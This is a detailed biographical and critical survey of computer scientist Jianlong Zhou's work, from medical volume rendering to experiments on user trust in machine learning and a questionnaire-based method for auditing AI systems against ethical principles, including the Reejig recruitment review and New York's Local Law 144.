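# Jianlong Zhou: career and research in human-centred AI

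## Education, research posts and present role

Jianlong Zhou is a computer scientist at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). He works on human-centred AI, which is designed and judged by how well it serves the people who use it or are affected by it. He is known mainly for experiments on when people trust the predictions of machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data. He ran many of these experiments with Fang Chen, a data scientist who leads his team. He has also helped develop a method for checking AI systems against ethical principles and has written about explanation and fairness, sometimes with the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger.

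He came to this field fairly late, after roughly ten years of research on displaying medical scans so that doctors can see what is inside. The name Jianlong Zhou is common, so the scan researcher and the trust researcher could be different people. The bibliography *Jianlong Zhou* lists both kinds of paper under a single ORCID, an identifier that researchers register to distinguish their work from that of namesakes. However, software compiled the list, and a few of its 99 entries seem out of place, such as a 2023 paper on radio resources for vehicle networks. *Topology-aware illumination design for volume rendering* (2016) is better evidence that they are the same person, because it continues the work of his doctoral thesis and has Chen among its authors.

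### Medical images, 1999 to 2008

Zhou completed a master's degree in engineering at Chongqing University in 1999, then spent two years as a research assistant in image and video processing at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In 2001 he joined Klaus Tönnies's computer vision group at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg in Germany.

A CT scan is a block of numbers, one for each tiny cube (a "voxel") of the body. To turn the block into a picture, volume rendering software sends an imaginary ray from each point of the screen through the block and adds up the colour and opacity along the way. In the resulting picture, tumours and blood vessels are usually hidden behind other parts of the body. Zhou, Hinz and Tonnies (2002), working in Magdeburg, proposed a kind of lens to deal with this in *Focal region-guided feature-based volume rendering*. The user places a small region inside the scan, and the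 software draws that region in detail and reduces everything around it to shapes and outlines.

*Focal Region-Based Volume Rendering* (Zhou, Wang and Tönnies, 2006), published four years later, gives the fullest account of the lens. Outside the lens, the program keeps only the voxels where the steepness of change in the values peaks, which are mostly the boundaries between tissues. Inside it, the program traces only the part of each ray that passes through the sphere or cube the user has chosen. On a liver scan of 256 × 256 × 60 voxels, an ordinary PC of the time took about 40 seconds to draw the surroundings. It could then redraw a small spherical lens once every second or two, which is too slow for smooth movement.

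In between, Zhou, Döring and Tönnies (2005), in *Control of Object Visibility in Volume Rendering*, had tried fading things out by distance. The user picks a point, and the program adjusts the opacity of every voxel according to how far away it lies:

new opacity = old opacity × (a + b × (1 − d/D)^n)

Here d is the voxel's distance from the chosen point and D is the largest such distance in the scan. The user sets a, b and n. With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and n = 2, a voxel at the chosen point keeps its full opacity, one halfway out keeps 40 per cent and the farthest keeps 20 per cent. The method can also measure distance from the nearest edge of an object rather than from a point. In one example, the object was a set of multiple sclerosis lesions in a brain scan, and the method let the viewer see the lesions together with the tissue next to them.

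The 2005 paper lists Zhou at Magdeburg and the 2006 paper lists him at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, so he probably moved in one of those years. By 2008 he had affiliations in both Guangzhou and Sydney.

Zhou (2008), writing with Chun Xiao, Zhiyan Wang and Masahiro Takatsuka, also reported a small user test in which six people looked for structures in scans. Two were radiologists, two were researchers in medical visualisation and two were researchers in computer graphics. Each used three methods: the lens, ordinary volume rendering, and flicking through flat slices, as radiologists usually do.

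| Structure to find | Lens-guided search | Flat slices | Ordinary volume rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Lung nodule | 83.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

With six participants, 66.7 per cent is four people and 50 per cent is three, so the lens beat the slices by one person on lymph nodes and tied with them on lung nodules. It clearly beat ordinary volume rendering, the weaker of the two alternatives. The participants also rated the lens harder to learn than the other two methods, and nobody measured how long the searches took. These results are weak evidence that the lens works, but they show that Zhou was judging a piece of software by what people managed to do with it well before he wrote about machine learning.

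### The doctoral thesis

Zhou took his doctorate at the University of Sydney, where Takatsuka directed the visualisation laboratory. *Semi-automatic transfer function generation for volumetric data visualization using contour tree analyses* (Zhou, 2011) dealt with a problem common to all the earlier papers.

A transfer function assigns a colour and an opacity to each value in a scan. A simple one for a CT scan might make air invisible, soft tissue faint red and bone solid white. Finding a good one usually takes a lot of trial and error, but trial and error cannot solve a problem that Zhou and colleagues had described in 2005. An organ and its neighbours often have similar values, so a transfer function based only on values will show all of them or none.

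The contour tree is one way around this problem. As water slowly drains from a flooded, hilly landscape, each hilltop emerges as an island with its own shoreline. Two shorelines join when their islands meet at a pass, and a shoreline splits when land closes around a bay and leaves a lake. The contour tree records these events, and each of its branches follows one shoreline from the level where it appears to the level where it joins another, splits or vanishes. In a scan, the water level is a value such as tissue density, and the shorelines are closed surfaces in three dimensions.

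Two structures of equal density can then lie on different branches, because their surfaces are separate, so software can treat them differently. Weber, Dillard and colleagues let each branch have its own transfer function in *Topology-controlled Volume Rendering*. At Sydney, Zhou and Takatsuka (2009) used properties of the tree to generate the transfer function in *Automatic Transfer Function Generation Using Contour Tree Controlled Residue Flow Model*, so users no longer had to build it by hand.

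The 2009 title uses "automatic" where the thesis uses "semi-automatic", which seems the more accurate word. A contour tree contains no anatomical information, so someone still has to check whether the picture makes sense. Two touching organs of the same density may well share a branch, and noise in the scan adds branches that correspond to nothing in the body. Zhou also published a book on the subject under nearly the same title as the thesis. The stated aim of Zhou (2012), in *Gaining Insights Into Volumetric Data Visualization*, was to make the analysis of such data more efficient. The 2016 paper with Chen extended the tree's use from colour to lighting, setting the illumination of each structure automatically.

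### Adelaide, Janelia Farm and NICTA

Zhou was a research associate at the Wearable Computer Lab of the University of South Australia, in Adelaide, around the time of his thesis. His first publication from there appeared in 2010, so he seems to have started before the thesis came out. The project, which included engineers from General Motors and its Australian subsidiary Holden, dealt with inspecting spot welds on car bodies. Inspectors normally look up each weld on a drawing and then find it on the metal. Zhou and his co-authors instead projected a marker onto each weld, and the marker's shape indicated which test to carry out. One of the benefits they claimed was a lower cognitive load, meaning that the task takes up less of a person's limited working memory. They left a thorough evaluation for later. Cognitive load later became one of the main variables in Zhou's experiments on trust.

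By 2012 he was in the United States, at the Janelia Farm research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research. His next known employer was National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre for information technology, but it is unclear when he joined. In 2014 his publications shifted towards inferring people's abilities and mental states from signals, starting with a paper that predicted skill in mathematics from the way people used a pen.

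The earliest record of Zhou in Chen's group is a project page from CSIRO's Data61, *Making Machine Learning Transparent* (2015), dated 6 February 2015, which lists seven people, including Chen and Zhou. Data61 is the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and according to a staff profile at UNSW, it came out of a merger between NICTA and CSIRO's Digital Productivity team. The merger dates from 2015, since the NICTA posts end and the Data61 posts begin that year in the career record of one research leader, CSIRO's *Liming Zhu*. Somebody probably rewrote the project page after the merger and may have updated the list of people too, so the February date may not apply to the list. But the page's slogan, "Be informed and be involved", is also the title of a 2015 conference paper of Zhou's, so he was certainly on the project by about then.

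Chen had been at NICTA much longer. Her CV, *Distinguished Professor Fang Chen*, lists a deanship at Beijing Jiaotong University, where she also took her doctorate, followed by a year at Intel and four at Motorola. She led a research group at NICTA and then Data61 from 2004 to 2018. Much of that work was about infrastructure, such as predicting which water pipes will fail, and it won her team the 2018 Eureka Prize for Excellence in Data Science, a national science award. The CV also lists projects on cognitive load in emergency and bushfire control centres and on "trust calibration" between people and machines, so she was already working on what later became Zhou's subject. He brought ten years of experience in visualising complex data.

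### Trust and trustworthiness

The Data61 project started from a practical problem: an expert such as a water engineer may know nothing about machine learning, and so not know how to interpret a model's predictions. CSIRO's Data61 proposed to show users what a model is doing while it runs, to study how uncertainty affects their confidence, and to judge a model by the quality of the decisions people make with it, not just by its output. That last idea is a fairly pure form of human-centred AI, since even an accurate model scores badly if engineers ignore or misread it.

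The stated goal was to help users "make high quality decisions confidently". These are two separate goals, because a person can be confident in a poor decision. User trust is how far a person is willing to rely on a system's output. Researchers measure it through ratings, behaviour (such as whether the person follows the system's advice) or bodily signals. A system is trustworthy if it has properties that justify reliance, such as reliability, fairness and transparency.

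An experiment in which some feature makes people trust a system more does not show that the feature is good, because the system may not deserve the extra trust. If an engineer distrusts a model that predicts pipe failures well, and digs up the wrong street as a result, more trust would help her. But if the model is poor and she follows it because its charts look convincing, anything that raises her trust further will do harm. Whether a system deserves trust has to be established by testing the system, not by giving users a questionnaire. Zhou has worked both on how much users trust systems, through the trust experiments, and on whether systems deserve that trust, through the ethics checks.

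### The move to UTS

Chen moved to UTS in 2018, and Zhou moved there at about the same time. *Human and Machine Learning*, the 2018 book he edited with her, lists his affiliation as Data61, and a 2019 paper lists it as UTS. The two therefore overlapped at NICTA and Data61 from at least 2015 until 2018, and at UTS since 2018 or 2019. Zhidong Li, another of the seven people on the Data61 project, also moved to UTS.

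Chen is executive director of the UTS Data Science Institute, according to UTS's *Fang Chen*, a profile that includes an award from 2026. The institute does applied work for businesses, government and community groups, including projects that UTS lists on water pipes, road safety, life insurance, parcel delivery and community cricket. It also works on ethical AI. UTS says this work started from the view that most ethical frameworks "amount to high-level guidelines only" and that industry needs tools it can use.

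Zhou's own position is less well documented. In a news item of 13 May 2022 about an ethics review of recruitment software, UTS (2022) called him an associate professor in the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology and a member of the research team that Chen led. An undated author biography gives his title as senior lecturer, the rank below associate professor in Australia. The biography is presumably older, so he was probably promoted by May 2022. The exact year of his promotion is unclear, as is whether his title has changed since.

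## How uncertainty and mental effort affect trust in predictions

Zhou and Chen's work on trust grew partly out of the problem of water engineers having to rely on models they can't interpret. A utility can train such a model on past pipe failures and use its predictions to decide where to spend the inspection budget. According to CSIRO's Data61, the expert chooses some parameters, supplies the data and gets an output without seeing how the model produced it.

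Zhou and Chen's "transparent machine learning" aims to let experts in other fields understand what a model has inferred from the data without first studying algorithms or mathematics. Most researchers who want to make models easier to understand try to explain how a model reached its output. Zhou's idea of transparency also includes measuring how hard users find a decision and how much they trust the prediction behind it. The 2018 book *Human and Machine Learning* brings together work on explaining models and on how people respond to them.

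### The water pipe experiment

The best known of the trust experiments tested what happens when people can see how uncertain a prediction is. Zhou, Arshad and colleagues presented it at the INTERACT conference in September 2017, in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust*. The 42 participants played the part of a water company's planner. Fourteen did research in machine learning, 19 did research in other fields and nine were administrative staff. The paper won the Brian Shackel Award, given to one paper at each INTERACT conference. The award is meant to draw attention to human-centred design, according to Hanze's *Brian Shackle Award* (the university's spelling).

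Each participant saw two simulated models, drawn as curves. The horizontal axis showed how much of the pipe network the company would inspect, and the vertical axis showed the share of failures the model would catch. The participant picked a model and decided how much pipe to inspect, keeping the length short and the estimate precise. An "Automatic Predictive Assistant" also recommended an answer. The researchers simulated this assistant too and gave it only average accuracy. Participants could accept its recommendation, change it or ignore it, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 9.

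The curves came in three versions. The control version had plain lines. In the other two, each line widened into a band showing the range in which the true value should lie. In the condition the researchers called "risk", the bands did not overlap, so the choice between models was easy. In one example, inspecting 20 per cent of the network would catch 46 to 60 per cent of failures with one model and 15 to 25 per cent with the other. In the "ambiguity" condition, one band lay inside the other, and it was unclear which model would do better.

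These labels come from decision theory, where risk means the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and ambiguity means they are not. The displays fit these definitions only loosely, because both showed ranges without probabilities. They differed in how easy it was to tell the two models apart.

To raise cognitive load, the researchers asked participants to memorise three, five, seven or nine random digits before a task and recite them afterwards. More digits leave less working memory for reading the curves. Each participant completed 36 tasks in random order, covering every combination of display and load three times.

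### What happened to trust

Zhou and colleagues concluded that showing uncertainty raises trust when people have spare mental capacity and lowers it when they don't. They reason that someone holding three digits in mind can make sense of the uncertainty bands and so finds the assistant's advice reasonable, while someone holding nine cannot.

The statistics support only part of this. There are also two versions of them, because Zhou, Luo and Chen later analysed what appears to be the same experiment in *Effects of Personality Traits on User Trust in Human-Machine Collaborations*. The later paper does not cite the earlier one, but the tasks match, and each paper reports 42 participants, ten of them women. The overall tests in the table check for any difference in trust among the conditions, and the last column lists the pair that differed.

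| Conditions compared | Overall test, 2017 paper | Overall test, personality paper | Pair that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four loads, overlapping bands | χ²(3) = 12.363, p < .006 | χ²(3) = 14.455, p = .002 | Lower trust with nine digits than with three |
| Three displays, three digits | χ²(2) = 11.227, p < .004 | χ²(2) = 10.492, p = .005 | Higher trust with overlapping bands than with separate bands |
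| Three displays, nine digits | χ²(2) = 10.356, p < .006 | χ²(2) = 5.972, p = .05 | Lower trust with separate bands than with plain lines |

The third row supports the claim that showing uncertainty lowers trust under high load, although the overall result is borderline in the later analysis. The second row does not support the claim that it raises trust under low load, because trust was not significantly higher with bands than with plain lines. The only significant difference was between the two kinds of band.

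In the personality paper, Zhou and colleagues also reported no significant interaction between uncertainty and load. The main finding is that the effect of showing uncertainty depends on how busy the person is, which is an interaction between the two. The finding may still be true, because a test with 42 participants could easily have missed a real interaction, but the prize-winning experiment does not establish it.

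### Advice for designers

Zhou and colleagues recommended that interfaces show a model's uncertainty. They advised designers to avoid overlapping uncertainty bands, show them only when the user's mental load is low, or find a clearer way to draw them. They also wanted the interface to track the user's trust and mental load and adapt to both. For example, it might show the full bands to a planner at her desk but only a plain line to an operator dealing with three burst mains at once.

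In the personality paper, the researchers went further and proposed assigning people to tasks by temperament, such as giving anxious introverts high-load work without uncertainty displays. A study of 42 people, split into high and low groups on five traits using a ten-item questionnaire, is far too little evidence for such advice. The researchers also based the advice on who trusted the assistant more rather than who made better decisions.

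The advice on displays has the same weakness. Hiding uncertainty from a busy operator may keep her trust up, but only by withholding a warning. A person who is too busy to check a recommendation has good reason to trust it less, so the drop in trust under high load could have been sensible. The 2017 paper can't settle this, because it leaves the relation between trust and performance for future work. In one driving study that Zhou and colleagues cite in the personality paper, drivers who could see an autonomous car's uncertainty trusted it less, and the researchers took this as a sign that their trust better matched the car's abilities. In another, showing the car's uncertainty helped drivers take over more safely.

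### Trust in good and bad models

Two experiments from 2019 varied the system's accuracy, so they test more directly whether people trust the systems that deserve it. In the first, *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues let people check a prediction against the past cases that influenced it. They trained two neural networks on real records of 9,062 pipes, one with 90 per cent accuracy and one with 55 per cent, and identified the pipes in the training data that had most influenced each prediction.

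The obvious way to measure a pipe's influence is to delete its record, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but repeating that for every record would take far too long. The researchers used an approximation instead:

influence of training pipe z on the prediction for pipe t ∝ −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a pipe, and ∇L is how that error changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained model. Roughly, a training pipe has a lot of influence if learning from it changes the parameters in a way that strongly affects the error on pipe t.

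The 22 participants had to decide whether to replace a pipe that the model predicted would fail. They first learned how accurate the model was, then saw the ten most influential training pipes, the ten least influential, both sets or neither. When the model was 90 per cent accurate, participants trusted the prediction more if they saw the most influential pipes than if they saw none (p < .001). When it was 55 per cent accurate, none of the displays made a significant difference to trust.

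This result is more encouraging than that of the 2017 experiment, because the extra information increased trust only in the good model. It is still weak evidence that checking past cases protects people from bad models. The participants already knew that the poor model was right only 55 per cent of the time, and that alone may have made them distrust it. An engineer with a poor model may not know its accuracy. Even the good model is wrong about one time in ten, and the researchers did not report whether the past cases helped anyone spot those errors.

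The other 2019 experiment was mainly the work of Kun Yu, with Zhou as fourth of five authors. For *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues asked 30 people to check drinking glasses in an imaginary factory. Their only guide was a warning light that marked glasses as faulty. After each decision, they found out whether the glass was really faulty. They checked 30 glasses with each of seven versions of the light, which ranged in accuracy from 30 to 90 per cent.

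After one glass, people trusted all seven lights about equally. After five, they trusted the more accurate lights more, and by about the 25th glass their trust had stabilised. Trust rose over time for lights that were at least 70 per cent accurate and fell for the rest, so Yu and colleagues proposed 70 per cent as a threshold for designers to consider.

The accuracies went up in steps of ten points, so the turning point could lie anywhere between 60 and 70 per cent. It probably also depends on the stakes, since a 70 per cent success rate is useful in a weather forecast but unacceptable in brakes. Yu and colleagues warned against generalising from such a simple system. There is stronger evidence that people who get immediate feedback quickly learn which systems are better. A water engineer may wait a year to find out whether a pipe fails, so she has much less chance to learn this way.

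The glass experiment also tested whether behaviour can stand in for ratings. Yu and colleagues fitted a line to how often people followed the light:

share of decisions that follow the light = 0.47 × perceived accuracy + 0.521

By this formula, a person who thinks the light is never right would still follow it 52 per cent of the time. That is odd, because with only two options, such a person could expect to be right every time by doing the opposite. People who gave the light the lowest trust rating still followed it in 80 per cent of their decisions over the first five glasses, and in 47 per cent over the last five. Following a system once is therefore weak evidence of trust, and Yu and colleagues recommended looking at a series of decisions.

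### Counting right answers

A more recent experiment on uncertainty displays measured people's decisions rather than their trust. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails with help from an AI system that ranked eight possible replies. One group saw the system's confidence as decimal numbers, and the other saw it as traffic lights. The top-ranked reply was wrong for two of the ten emails, and the right one was ranked second.

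For one of those emails, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. Of the people shown traffic lights, 45 out of 51 chose correctly, compared with 35 out of 53 shown numbers. For the other email, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and got a yellow light, while the right one scored 0.24 and got a red light. The people shown numbers did better on this email, with 51 out of 53 choosing correctly, compared with 43 out of 51 shown traffic lights.

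Two emails are a very small sample. Everyone also saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it is better than hiding it. The experiment does give a reason to doubt the advice to avoid ambiguous displays. Two yellow lights are about as ambiguous as two overlapping bands, but the lights seem to have helped people by making them choose for themselves. Neither format significantly changed how demanding people found the work. But Markus and colleagues did not deliberately vary mental load, so they did not test Zhou's main claim.

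### Can sensors measure trust?

Asking people to rate their trust after every decision is impractical at work, so an interface that adapts to trust must measure it another way. Zhou and Chen hoped to use bodily signals. They had already co-written *Robust Multimodal Cognitive Load Measurement* (2016), a book on the related problem of estimating mental effort from several kinds of signal at once. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the trust project through its Asian office from 2014 to 2017, according to Chen's final report, *Trust Measurement using Multimodal Behavioral Analysis and Uncertainty-Aware Trust Calibration* (2018). Chen named aviation and military command among the settings where trust in machines matters.

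In an early study, *Measurable Decision Making with GSR and Pupillary Analysis for Intelligent User Interface*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2015) measured decisions rather than trust. Fourteen people chose driving routes while sensors recorded their pupils and their galvanic skin response (GSR), a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Conductance depends on sweat and rises with arousal. Using the GSR data, the best program told hard tasks from easy ones 75.2 per cent of the time.

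The galvanic skin response (GSR) result was barely better than the 71 per cent a program would score by always answering "easy", since five of the seven tasks counted as easy. One of the five "GSR features" was the time the person took, which can be measured without a sensor. Pupil size did slightly worse, with a best score of 72.5 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues suggested that changes in brightness may have interfered.

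The researchers also recorded GSR in the 2017 water pipe experiment. With overlapping bands, skin responses grew as people held more digits in mind (p = .008 for total response size), and trust fell in the same condition. Chen concluded that GSR could track changes in trust. But the effort of memorising nine digits could produce the same signal even if trust had not changed. Effort does not fully explain the result either, because the responses did not grow significantly with the other two displays, where the digits were just as hard to remember. Separating trust from effort would require comparing each person's signal with that person's own trust ratings at a fixed memory load, but Chen reported only comparisons between conditions.

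The 2019 experiment with influential pipes is a better test, because people trusted the model with 90 per cent accuracy significantly more than the one with 55 per cent, whichever display they saw. Zhou and colleagues recorded GSR and blood volume pulse, which measures blood flow in the finger. Some features of both signals differed between displays when the model was accurate, and the researchers proposed these features as indicators of trust. But they found no significant difference in either signal between the two models.

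## Checking an AI system against ethical principles

Zhou and Chen have also worked on checking whether AI systems deserve trust. This work began with the complaint that governments, companies and researchers had written dozens of lists of general ethical principles for AI, such as fairness and privacy, but had given developers little help in applying them.

They made this argument in a survey and a UTS report, both from 2020, and again in a position paper published online in 2022. The later texts reuse much of the earlier ones.

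### Too many principles

*A Survey on Ethical Principles of AI and Implementations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier review of 84 sets of guidelines and adds a Chinese set that the review had missed. No principle appears in every set, but the sets overlap a lot. Transparency is the most common principle, followed by justice and fairness.

A developer can agree with all 85 lists and still not know what to change in her software. Zhou and colleagues found some practical tools, such as model cards, which are short documents reporting how well a model works for different groups of people. But most tools in a typology they cite apply when developers are gathering data or testing a model, and none are for checking that a system still reflects human values once people are using it.

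In their position paper in *AI Ethics*, Zhou and Chen divide the work into three stages: identify, implement and apply. People first agree on the principles. They then make the principles usable by writing standards and setting up committees to judge whether a system meets them. Finally, they check real systems. Zhou and Chen argue that most of the effort has gone into identifying principles, partly because every organisation wants to show its position. They ask whether each organisation needs its own list.

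In the UTS report *Ethics of AI*, Chen and Zhou (2020) name five principles that they consider mandatory for any AI system.

| Mandatory principle | What the validation covers |
|---|---|
| Community benefit | A clear benefit or insight for the community or government |
| Transparency | Traceability, communication, explainability |
| Fairness | Avoiding bias, accessibility, involving the people concerned |
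| Accountability | Auditability, reporting harm, documenting trade-offs, redress |
| Privacy | Data protection, data quality, access to data |

In their position paper, Zhou and Chen credit nearly the same five principles to the government of New South Wales, so this list is not entirely new. It oddly omits reliability, which CSIRO's Data61 included in its own list. A recruitment program could be transparent, fair and careful with personal data, and still recommend the wrong people.

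Zhou and Chen also write very little about catastrophic risk, and mostly when listing other people's concerns. The survey repeats someone else's list of nine ethical issues, which includes "evil genies" (systems that grant a wish with terrible unforeseen consequences), and mentions that the Future of Life Institute works on existential risk. The position paper includes existential risk in a similar borrowed list. Their own example of risk is a credit-scoring system, where they suggest that a privacy breach may do more harm than unfairness. Focusing on harms of this size is sensible for checking recruitment software, but they did not design the method for systems that could cause a disaster.

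### Questionnaires and committees

The method is a set of questionnaires on a web platform. Developers answer qualitative questions about what they have done, for example to protect personal data, and quantitative questions that require measurements, such as how fair the data and the model are or how well the system's explanations work. The platform has separate accounts for AI suppliers, validators and administrators. Administrators can adapt the questionnaires to each project and add new principles as the field changes. At the end, the supplier gets a summary of what it has done well and what it could improve. The UTS report also describes a certificate for suppliers whose answers meet "the necessary standards", covering both the product and the way the organisation builds AI.

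Zhou and colleagues had argued for checklists in the survey because people who are not AI experts can understand them, developers can easily update and extend them, and an industry could eventually turn one into a standard. They treated purely technical tests as a supplement because those tests may confuse people who use a system in their work.

Zhou and colleagues took the idea from medical research, where scientists have to identify the risks of a study, reduce them and compare them with the benefits. They admitted that this approach has theoretical and practical problems, but pointed out that it became the default in medicine anyway. The comparison also falls short because a patient can refuse to join a trial. Zhou and colleagues suggested something like informed consent for the users of AI, but the user of recruitment software is the recruiter, and the applicant, who bears most of the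 risk, may not know that the software exists.

Checklists also face more general objections. The answers are subjective, as Zhou and Chen acknowledge in the position paper, which calls for more objective tests but doesn't specify most of them. Developers also report on their own systems. The platform's validators and measurements partly address this, but a validator who sees only what the supplier chose to write down can easily miss a problem.

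In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues favour treating ethics as a continuing part of design rather than a checklist. Zhou and Chen would probably agree, since they want developers to consider ethics at every stage from the business case to monitoring after release.

Sanderson and colleagues' interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO also give a good reason to use checklists. The interviewers showed each person a summary of eight principles and asked which three or four mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, fairness in only ten and human-centred values in three. Some of them may build systems where fairness hardly matters, but a checklist would at least have made all 21 think about fairness.

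Zhou and Chen's main safeguard against weak answers is an ethics committee modelled on those that review research on human beings. It would examine systems that an organisation builds or buys, and could recommend changes or advise against using them. They want members from AI, law, philosophy, economics, health and other fields, along with business strategists to help decide how much time and money to spend on ethical risks. They also want peers to review the committee members' work.

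They argue that the committee's ethical requirements should be compulsory, because a company can ignore optional advice whenever a product is late or expensive to fix. This seems right, but they don't say who would give the committee the power to enforce them. A company's own committee, with the company's strategists on it, would find it hard to stop a profitable product. They mention that Google closed its external AI advisory board a week after setting it up, but they use this to show how hard it is to choose members.

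### What counts as a pass?

Even a powerful committee needs a way to decide whether an answer is good enough. Zhou and Chen illustrate the problem with faithfulness, a measure from −1 to 1 of how well an explanation matches what a model does. They ask whether an explanation that scores 0.55 passes.

Suppose a hiring model scores an applicant, and an explanation rates how important each piece of information was to that score. A tester removes each piece in turn and records how far the score falls. Faithfulness is the correlation between those falls and the importance ratings.

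| Information removed | Importance in the explanation | Fall in the applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 4 | 3 |
| Skills test | 3 | 4 |
| Degree | 2 | 1 |
| Home address | 1 | 2 |

The correlation here is 0.6, slightly better than the score in Zhou and Chen's question. The explanation correctly ranks experience and skills highest, which may be all the applicant wants to know. But it ranks her address last, even though her address mattered more than her degree. An auditor who suspects that the model uses addresses as a stand-in for race would call that a serious failure. Whether a score is good enough depends on what the explanation is for, so a single pass mark for all explanations would not make much sense.

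In Zhou and Chen's other example, a supplier is asked how it restricts access to user data. It answers in writing that it encrypts its connections to customers' systems with a protocol called Transport Layer Security. Zhou and Chen ask how anyone could decide whether this passes. A competent reader would send the answer back even without a pass mark, because encryption protects data on its way between computers, but the supplier hasn't explained which of its employees can open the database.

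They propose that governments and standards bodies set general requirements, with more detailed ones for each sector. A medical system might face strict rules on transparency, and a recruitment system strict rules on discrimination. They complained in the position paper that the relevant standards were still in development, although the engineering association IEEE had already published IEEE 7000, on dealing with ethical concerns during design, in 2021. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its use of AI, followed in 2023. Both standards mainly describe processes to follow, and neither sets a minimum score for faithfulness.

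It is hard to know what a certificate from 2020 would have meant. The 2020 report made certificates depend on meeting the necessary standards, but two years later Zhou and Chen were still asking for standards that would define a pass.

Fairness in hiring does have a well-known numerical test, the four-fifths rule. It treats a selection process as having an adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Suppose a program shortlists 30 per cent of the women who apply and 50 per cent of the men:

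30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

That is below 0.8, so the program fails. The rule is easy to apply but crude. With only ten women and ten men, the program would have picked three women and five men, and picking one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the program chose suitable people, so a program that picked names at random would almost always pass if there were enough applicants.

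### New York's hiring law

Zhou and Chen present the four-fifths rule as an example of a government setting a pass mark. They incorrectly state that New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, requires bias audits to meet the rule.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

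The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published the city's detailed rules after the position paper came out, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors have to calculate the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, which may explain the confusion, but the rules set no pass mark either. In one worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of the Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of the Hispanic men. The ratio is 0.33, which the example does not describe as a failure.

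The department confirms in its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied, but failing to publish the results breaks the law even if they are perfectly equal. The 0.33 could still get the employer into trouble under other laws against discrimination. But Local Law 144 has the gap that Zhou and Chen complain about, because it requires a measurement without setting an acceptable result.

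*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and sex, so they could miss a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. Under the final rules, a tool needs an audit only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview may not need one.

Missing data is a further problem. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of published audits under the law, reports that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule when people whose race or sex is unknown are taken into account. Eightfold, a hiring software company, reports ratios above 0.8 for all seven racial and ethnic groups on its *Responsible AI* page. These figures cover 15.4 million candidates but leave out another 85.6 million records with no known race or ethnicity, about 85 per cent of the total.

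In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less reliable source with no named author, reports that among 32 companies, the city had found one possible breach and the state auditors found 17.

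The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city may also be getting stricter in general. WilmerHale lawyers predicted more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, in a November client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

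### The Reejig review

The best-known use of Zhou and Chen's method is a review of software from the Sydney company Reejig. The software combines an organisation's records on its staff and job candidates, identifies their skills and matches them to openings. It also helps recruiters explain why it recommended someone. UTS (2020) announced that its researchers had spent two years developing and testing the assessment process, and had assessed Reejig's algorithms for transparency, privacy, bias and accountability. The November 2020 report mentions a review of an unnamed company's talent-shortlisting platform, using data from big consulting firms. The company was almost certainly Reejig.

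The researchers used data analysis and computer models as well as checklists, according to the May 2022 news item from UTS. In it, Zhou said that people broadly agreed on ethical principles but lacked the standards and tools to apply them. "We provided the tools the market needed," he said. He also thought the work could speed up AI adoption by helping companies build in ethical safeguards.

UTS expected the review to make Reejig's customers, such as Woolworths and KPMG, more confident in the software. Outsiders have very little information for judging whether that confidence is deserved, because neither UTS announcement gives any figures from the tests and the audit's numbers do not appear to be public. Ratios of 0.81 and 0.99 would both pass the four-fifths rule, but a customer would want to know the actual ratio, which groups it compared and how many people it was based on. Eightfold's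 figures have a major gap, but they are public, so readers can see it.

The claim of independence is also doubtful. UTS called the review independent in both announcements, but in the first it also called Reejig its "industry partner". It opened the second by saying that its researchers had partnered with Reejig "to develop" the audited AI, and it listed three people from the company on the research team: chief executive Siobhan Savage, chief data scientist Shujia Zhang and Mike Reed. These three are also half of the 2020 survey's six authors, and they helped make the case for this kind of review in that paper, probably while their own company was under review.

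New York's rules did not apply to the project, but they offer a useful comparison. They disqualify an auditor who helped develop the tool or has a material financial interest in the company that makes it. The UTS researchers might meet that test if they worked only on the assessment, but they would fail it if they also helped improve the software. It is unclear who paid for the work, and a copy of the 2020 media release from UTS lists the funder as "N/A". Zhou and Chen declare no conflict of interest in the position paper, which describes the platform without naming Reejig.

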